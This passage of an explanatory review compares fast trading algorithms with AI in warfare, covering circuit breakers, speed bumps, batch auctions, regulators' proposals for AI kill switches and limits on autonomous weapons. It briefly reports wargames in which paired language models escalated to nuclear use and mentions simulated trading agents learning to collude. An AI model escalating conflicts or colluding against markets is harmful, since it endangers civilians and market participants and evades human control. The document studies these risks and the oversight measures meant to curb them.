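Some market simulations vary speed directly. In *Fools Rush In*, Hanifan and Cartlidge (2019) pointed out that researchers had spent two decades comparing trading strategies while ignoring how long each took to compute. They timed the strategies over 52 million calls, then gave faster ones proportionally more chances to act in a simulated market.

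The most interesting contest was between two trading programs, Adaptive-Aggressive and Shaver. Adaptive-Aggressive estimates the price at which supply and demand will balance and adjusts its offers as it learns. Shaver just improves on the best current offer by the smallest permitted amount, unless that would cause a loss. When both had equal chances to act, Adaptive-Aggressive made more money, as earlier studies had found. But it needed 9.5 microseconds per decision, compared with 6.9 for Shaver, and Shaver made more money once the simulation accounted for this difference.

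A 38 per cent speed advantage was therefore enough for the simpler program to do better. This is stronger evidence than the London exchange records that competition on speed favours simple rules. But most of the other pairings showed no significant difference, and being faster sometimes made a program do worse. Shaver did better when it was slower than a naive program that always offered the worst price it would accept, because Shaver could then wait for those generous offers.

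Hanifan and Cartlidge assumed that a program's chances to trade depend only on its computing time, ignoring network delays. Their market also had no sudden news, so it had no races to snipe out-of-date offers, where a small delay costs the most.

In 2001, IBM researchers had programs trade against people in an experimental market, but slowed the programs to act about once every second or every five seconds. The programs still did better than the people, so their advantage didn't come from superhuman reflexes. Later experiments that Hanifan and Cartlidge review found that faster programs could make the people in the same market trade less efficiently. When the programs were much faster than the people, traders mostly dealt with others of similar speed.

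### When similar machines meet

In both fields, copies of the same program can amplify whatever they are inclined to do. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 used nuclear weapons and finished their game in 7 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 spent 40 turns avoiding their use. Each pair played only one game, and the scenarios differed. The Q-learning investors either all kept their money in the fund or all withdrew it. But using the same model doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. The language models in the fund disagreed with one another, and those tested by Jensen and colleagues often gave inconsistent answers.

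A mixture of models is more useful in a market than in a crisis. When most programs are selling, one that behaves differently can buy, and a lower price gives it more reason to. Payne's games have no equivalent of this buyer, and his scoring penalizes a side that shows restraint when the other does not. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in its four games without a deadline against other models, and lost all of them. To stop a flash war, one side has to respond with less force than it receives. The scoring counts that as losing, though a real government might prefer losing some territory to further escalation.

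Rival armies that learn to hold back save lives, whereas traders who do so cheat everyone else in the market. In both fields, restraint is easier when the two sides meet repeatedly. Trading programs can practise it over millions of simulated trades, but no state can learn it by fighting thousands of wars, and practice against a simulated enemy is useful only to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

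League and Dawson have proposed running a few hundred games with one fixed model, varying whether it has an explicit goal and whether it chooses from a list. Researchers could test the speed claim in the same games by adding a human commander who can halt the fighting after one, ten or a hundred exchanges.

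## Rules that slow, halt or bound fast machines

Stock exchanges have halted real trading many times, while wargames can only simulate a commander halting the fighting. Exchanges and their regulators have also limited the orders one firm can send, delayed orders by fractions of a millisecond, and tried auctions in place of trading that favors the fastest order. An army can adopt some of these rules for its own weapons, but no authority can impose them on both sides of a war.

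### Halting a falling market

The New York Stock Exchange introduced circuit breakers after 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell almost 23 per cent. Under current American rules, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A 13 per cent fall stops it again, and a 20 per cent fall closes the market for the day.

The flash crash of 2010 didn't trigger the market-wide circuit breaker, so regulators added one for each share. For most of the day, a large company's shares can't trade more than 5 per cent away from their average price over the previous five minutes. This limit works at machine speed, but if offers stay at it for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes to give people time to respond.

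Before 2020 the market-wide breaker had stopped trading only once, in 1997. The pandemic set it off four times in eight trading days:

| Date in March 2020 | Time of the halt in New York | Fall in the S&P 500 by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt. A 15-minute pause couldn't change the news that worried investors. But the fall never reached 13 per cent. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reported in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market. However, the exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody can observe what prices would have done without the halts.

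Halting too many individual securities can itself disrupt a market. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 funds and shares. A fund that holds hundreds of shares is hard to price once some of them stop trading, and several funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

### When a halt hastens selling

The main objection to circuit breakers is that investors who see a halt coming will sell before it arrives. Economists call this the magnet effect.

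Suppose the index is down 6 per cent and the market will close for the day if the fall reaches 7. An investor who needs cash can sell now or wait a minute. By then the index is equally likely to be down 5 per cent or 7. If the market were sure to stay open, waiting would cost nothing on average, since the expected price is still 6 per cent down. But a closure would lock the investor in until tomorrow, when the price might be 10 per cent down. On that assumption, waiting brings an average loss of 7.5 per cent, so the investor sells at once. If enough people reason this way, their selling pushes the fall to 7 per cent and closes the market.

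In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index had moved by 5 per cent and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. On 4 January, the first day the rule applied, the move reached 7 per cent about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it took about two minutes, and trading lasted less than 15 minutes in total that day. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days, and blamed a magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before a halt and so trigger it sooner.

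Investors had other reasons to sell that week. The currency was falling, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The design still looks bad, because only two percentage points separated a short pause from a full closure, compared with 13 in the United States. In a later model by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, a breaker that closes the market makes prices more volatile near the threshold and more likely to reach it.

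The American working group found no significant sign of the effect in March 2020. This is weak evidence, because three of the four halts came within five minutes of the opening, which left traders little time to rush to sell beforehand.

### Limits inside one firm

A circuit breaker responds to prices, so it acts only after the damage has started. Limits on a firm's own orders can act earlier. Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires any broker connected to an exchange to check orders automatically before sending them. The checks must block orders that are plainly wrong in price or size, and orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for a customer or the firm. The rule also ended "naked access", in which a broker let customers trade under its name without any checks.

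MiFID II, the European Union's main law on securities trading, has required similar controls since 2018. Firms must cap the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages a program can send. They also need a kill switch that cancels all their outstanding orders at once. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

Knight Capital made about 7,500 trades every five seconds during its failure, so even a perfect alert would have come late. Automatic caps have to limit trading in the first seconds, and the kill switch is for stopping whatever gets past them. Rule 15c3-5 had been in force for about a year when Knight failed, so the law already required the kind of control that would have saved the firm.

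A single firm's limits cannot stop a crash that many firms cause together. In the flash crash of 2010, market makers' own limits led some of them to stop trading, which helped to empty the market of orders.

### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a deliberate delay between an order reaching an exchange and the exchange acting on it. The American exchange IEX created part of its 350-microsecond delay with a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which light takes about 300 microseconds to cross.

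Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, list several designs. The main difference between them is who has to wait:

| Exchange | Who waits | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| IEX and NYSE American, United States | Everyone | 350 microseconds |
| TSX Alpha, Canada | Anyone trading against a standing offer | 1 to 3 milliseconds, at random |
| Aequitas NEO, Canada | Anyone trading against a standing offer | 3 to 9 milliseconds |
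| Eurex, Germany (some share options) | Anyone trading against a standing offer | 1 or 3 milliseconds |

If everyone waits equally long, messages arrive in the same order, so the fastest sniper still wins. IEX's delay helps because some orders there follow the market price automatically, and the exchange updates them without a delay while a sniper's order is still travelling through the coil. Market makers that send their own cancellations don't get this protection.

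If only the snipers wait, the market maker gets a head start. Khapko and Zoican tested both designs on 56 management students in Toronto, since trading firms don't reveal what they spend on speed. The students played 32 rounds in groups of three:

1. Each student received 10 or 20 coins, to keep or to spend on a faster connection. In one version, spending 20 coins cut the average delay from five seconds to two.
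2. A chance to trade at an out-of-date price appeared, worth 100 coins to whoever arrived first.
3. A computer playing the market maker tried to cancel the offer. If it got there before the students, none of them won anything.

The delays were random, with the same chance of ending at each moment however long they had already lasted. So if the market maker takes *m* seconds on average to cancel and has a head start of *d* seconds, the chance that its offer is still there when the head start ends is *e* to the power −*d*/*m*. If both are five seconds, the chance is 37 per cent. The students then race as they would have without the head start, but the 100 coins are worth only 37 to them on average.

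Without a speed bump, the students spent 75 per cent of their coins on speed. Delaying only the students cut their spending by 20 per cent, equivalent to a fall from 75 to 60 per cent of their coins. Lengthening this delay by two seconds cut spending by about another 8 per cent. Delaying the market maker as well changed almost nothing. The students still spent coins on speed because they were also racing one another, and a head start for the market maker doesn't affect which student arrives first.

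Khapko and Zoican expected random delays to encourage spending, because a student has more to gain from being quick when a rival gets unlucky, but they found no significant difference between random and fixed delays. The 20 per cent figure is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size, because students spent a few coins at a time on delays they could watch, while a trading firm buys a chain of radio towers that lasts for years.

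Tests on real exchanges have produced conflicting results. When TSX Alpha introduced its speed bump in 2015, one group of researchers found that trading became harder across the Canadian market, and another found no direct effect on the spread. The exchange changed its fees at the same time, so the effects of the two changes are difficult to separate. The bump could plausibly harm investors who split a large order between exchanges. The parts sent to other exchanges arrive first and reveal the order, so market makers on Alpha can withdraw their offers while the part sent there is waiting. This resembles the badly timed orders in Kuhle's model, except that the exchange adds the delay on purpose.

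The London records suggest another limit to delaying snipers. A one-millisecond delay would give even a rather slow market maker there time to cancel, but the slower firms seldom tried to, so the delay would rarely help them.

In February 2020 the SEC refused to let the exchange operator Cboe delay only incoming trades on one of its American share exchanges. This kind of selective delay worked better in the laboratory, but it openly discriminates between traders, which makes it hard to approve under American law.

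Johnson raised a wider worry about delaying one part of a network when other parts react to it. His example is half a second of trading in the energy company Suncor. Prices from several exchanges arrived late and in bunches, which looked like a burst of activity to programs using this slower feed. A few milliseconds after each bunch, the price began to move differently, and the last change was a sudden collapse. The example covers only one share on one afternoon, and the delays were accidental, so it is a stronger reason to release exchange data to researchers, as Johnson wanted, than to avoid speed bumps.

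### Auctions instead of races

The batch auctions that Budish and colleagues proposed target the race for speed more directly. Suppose an exchange collects orders for 100 milliseconds, then trades them all at a single price. A firm that is 0.1 milliseconds faster than its rivals gains from its lead only if news arrives during the 0.1 milliseconds near the end when it can still get an order in and they can't. The lead therefore matters for one piece of news in a thousand.

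An auction makes traders compete on price instead of speed. Suppose a share is now worth $100.05, but a market maker's old offer to sell at $100.01 is still standing. If orders were processed in a queue, ten snipers would race to buy at $100.01. In an auction they have to outbid one another, which pushes the price close to $100.05, so the market maker loses almost nothing by being slow.

Sceptics point out that an investor may have to wait for the next auction, and that an exchange using batches may lose business to one that trades immediately. In a laboratory experiment that Khapko and Zoican review, Eric Aldrich and Kristian López Vargas found that trading was easier in batches than in a continuous market, but the participants couldn't take their orders to a competing exchange.

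Taiwan's stock exchange ran batch auctions for years, most recently every five seconds, and replaced them with continuous trading on 23 March 2020. Its experience is poor evidence about the proposal for auctions every 100 milliseconds, partly because its interval was 50 times as long. The date is a bigger problem, because American shares reached their lowest point of the pandemic that same day, and a simple comparison of the weeks before and after would mostly measure the panic.

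### What regulators propose for AI agents

British firms already use AI agents widely, but seldom let them act freely. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey in October 2026 with 105 full responses. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of these firms used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46 per cent let agents act within defined restrictions, 22 per cent allowed conditional autonomy and 2 per cent, or about two firms, allowed broad autonomy.

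Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor, argues in *Agents of change* that the rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, so more sophisticated arrangements for accountability may be needed in place of a person in every loop. She worries that trading agents that respond alike to the same trigger could make a market fall worse. Among several questions for research, she asks whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown", and whether programmers could build public goals, such as an orderly market, into agents' objectives.

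The proposal has since gained a more senior supporter in Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported in September that he had called for a kill switch.

It isn't clear what should trigger an AI kill switch. A circuit breaker responds to price alone, but a switch for faulty AI requires someone to establish that AI is at fault, which took investigators of past crashes months. An exchange could instead stop all orders from AI systems whenever prices fell sharply. European firms already have to identify the algorithm behind each order, so some of the necessary labelling already exists. But some of those algorithms would be market makers, and removing them from a falling market could repeat what happened to individual shares in 2010. Halting all trading would avoid that problem, but ordinary circuit breakers already do that.

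The Bank of England is trying to learn more from simulations. Breeden told MPs in a letter that the tests would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that a parliamentary committee had accused the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority of a "wait-and-see approach". The Bank rejected the description.

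Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in 2024 that trading firms' algorithms need internal stop limits as well as outside human oversight with a kill switch, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. He was giving his own views, not the Bank's. Under his approach, a manager who chose a complex model over a simpler one would be responsible for any harm that came from the difference, which would give managers a reason to prefer programs they understand.

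Hall returned to the subject in a speech on 11 November 2026, warning that agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). These dangers need different remedies. A trading halt can interrupt a sudden fall, but a few programs that collude by learning to trade less aggressively, as in the simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, would not trigger one because they cause no crash.

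Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a similar list in Milan five days later. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that he expects herding because traders may rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data. He also warned that agents working for ordinary customers could speed up a bank run and overwhelm the usual safeguards, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

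Bank runs can already happen quickly without AI agents. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed it the next morning. A bank could add a speed bump by holding large automated withdrawals for a day. That would give staff and regulators time to act, but it would also give nervous customers a reason to withdraw their money before the hold began, another example of the magnet effect.

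Ravi Menon, Singapore's former central bank chief, told an investment conference that users should never give an AI agent standing access to anything where it could do irreversible damage, as The Business Times' *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (2026) reports. The Financial Conduct Authority will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Reports of near-misses would begin to fill a gap, because inquiries only cover failures that grow large.

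### What American policy requires of autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rule is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. An officer can satisfy it by considering where a defence system is and what it might hit before switching it on. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls such terms vague. The vagueness is partly deliberate, since a level of judgement that suits a torpedo may not suit a rifle.

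The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise to stop or ask for further instructions. Designers must reduce the chance and the consequences of unintended attacks. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

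The directive exempts some of the fastest systems from this senior review. To qualify, they must defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, operate under human supervision, and not select people as targets. The exemption makes sense, because a ship under missile attack has only seconds to respond and the missiles carry no people. But the record of Patriot and Phalanx shows that defensive systems make mistakes too.

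The directive doesn't apply to cyber operations at all, which is where Scharre thinks a flash war is most plausible.

It is also a policy, not a law, so a defence secretary can change it. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days, which gives legislators a chance to object but no veto.

### Human control of nuclear launch

Governments have gone further on nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a person in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision to use them, and Britain and France made similar commitments. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

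These promises are easy to make, because no government wants a computer to start a nuclear war. Outsiders cannot verify that they are kept. The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the American promise also covers the steps that inform it, including warning. This difference matters because a government could honour a promise about the decision while letting software determine nearly everything its leader sees. In 1979 people kept full control of the decision, and the danger came from a training scenario on their screens.

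Russia has not made an equivalent public promise. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in case a first strike killed its leaders. According to people who worked on it, sensors would monitor for signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with Moscow, and a few officers in a bunker would then decide whether to launch. Perimeter was stabilising in one respect, because leaders who trusted it to retaliate had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning.

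### War has no exchange

An exchange can stop buyers and sellers at the same instant, and after the flash crash the exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades. No equivalent authority can stop two opposing armies at once, and a ship's sinking can't be reversed.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law accepts that ordinary circuit breakers are impractical in combat because there is no central authority, and proposes a treaty to fill that role. States would agree on an "escalation metric" based on measures such as the number of combatants and fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too fast, every autonomous weapon and targeting system on both sides would automatically pause or scale back its attacks. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

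The essay considers the objection that an aggressor might take what it wants without setting off the breaker, and replies that designers could include subtler forms of aggression in the metric. It also accepts that defenders might suffer short-term defeats. It would be hard to persuade a government facing invasion to sign such a treaty, since a pause in the second hour would leave the invader holding whatever it had seized in the first.

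Each army could also dispute the other's figures for the metric, because each would have to calculate it from its own sensors, whereas exchange prices are public.

The essay points to the inspectors who enforce the chemical weapons ban as a precedent. They work over weeks and look for physical stocks and factories. But an army could disable its breaker by changing a line of code, and inspectors might not find out until the war had started.

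An expected halt can hasten attacks, just as it can hasten selling in markets. In August 2006, Israel expanded its ground offensive against Hezbollah when both sides knew a ceasefire was coming, and more than 30 Israeli soldiers died in the last 60 hours before it. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 similarly held back until a deadline was close. A military circuit breaker with a published threshold would give both sides a reason to use their best weapons just before they reached it.

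Markets also sometimes lack an authority that can halt all trading. In the sterling crash of 2016, the Chicago exchange could stop only its own futures, and nobody had authority over all the crypto exchanges in 2025. China's exchanges and regulator had full authority in January 2016, but their circuit breaker still failed. Control over every participant makes a halt possible, but the thresholds still have to be sensible.

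States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional weapons since 2014. A group of government experts was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement, and the countries with the most advanced weapons have the most to lose from one. The UN General Assembly, which needs only a majority, passed a resolution on the subject by 166 votes to 3 in December 2024, but such resolutions aren't binding.

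### Limits on area, time and targets

An army can limit its own weapons without a treaty. Such limits are more like a trading firm's limits on its own orders than a market-wide circuit breaker, because they work even if the other side sets none.

Rules that limit automatic weapons are older than computers. A convention signed at The Hague in 1907 banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. It also banned torpedoes that stayed dangerous after missing their target. A 1996 agreement requires most anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. Neither rule depends on a person reacting quickly, because the weapons disarm or destroy themselves.

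A drone that hunts for missile launchers might mistake one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a launcher. If it searches a wide area for two and a half hours and sees 500 lorries, the chance of at least one such mistake is 39 per cent. Restricting it to a tenth of the area and 15 minutes would cut the number of lorries to about 5 and the chance to half a per cent. The army would also be less likely to find a launcher unless it already knew roughly where to look, so the limit forces it to gather more information before launch, when people have time to think.

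Limits on target type can prevent some attacks that limits on area and time would allow. A drone confined to a few streets of Zaporizhzhia for five minutes could still attack a petrol station. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and to ban those that target people. Such a rule depends on the weapon's sensor identifying targets correctly. The Patriot battery in Kuwait was supposed to shoot at missiles, but its criteria were so broad that it classified a Tornado jet as one.

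The simplest limit is a cap on the number of attacks. A drone with one warhead can make only one mistaken attack, however fast it decides. This protection weakens when an army launches a thousand drones with the same fault.

Enemies will look for ways around any limit they learn about. If a ship's automatic mode fires only at fast objects, an attacker can send slow ones. Commanders may then widen the limits during a war, when they have the least time to test the result. But they have a selfish reason to keep some limits, because their own aircraft have to fly home through their own defences.

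### Hotlines and rules of conduct

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach John F. Kennedy in readable form. The two governments set up a direct line the following year. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios.

How much a call between leaders can prevent depends on the pace of the conflict. Leaders who speak within 15 minutes could intervene early in a clash between ships, but two programs attacking each other's networks could have gone through thousands of rounds by then. A call could still stop people from adding to the damage, because a government that quickly admits to a malfunction gives its rival a reason not to retaliate. This works only if the rival believes the admission, and a state that had attacked on purpose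 would also claim a malfunction.

A crisis call between governments also works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined.

Rules about how forces behave near each other can help prevent a clash before either side needs to call the other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. An automatic defence system might treat such an act as the start of an attack, so banning it removes one possible trigger for an exchange of fire. Ships and aircraft are easy to watch, and the two navies met every year to review violations. A similar agreement for computer networks would be much harder to enforce, because a state may need weeks to establish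 who carried out an attack.
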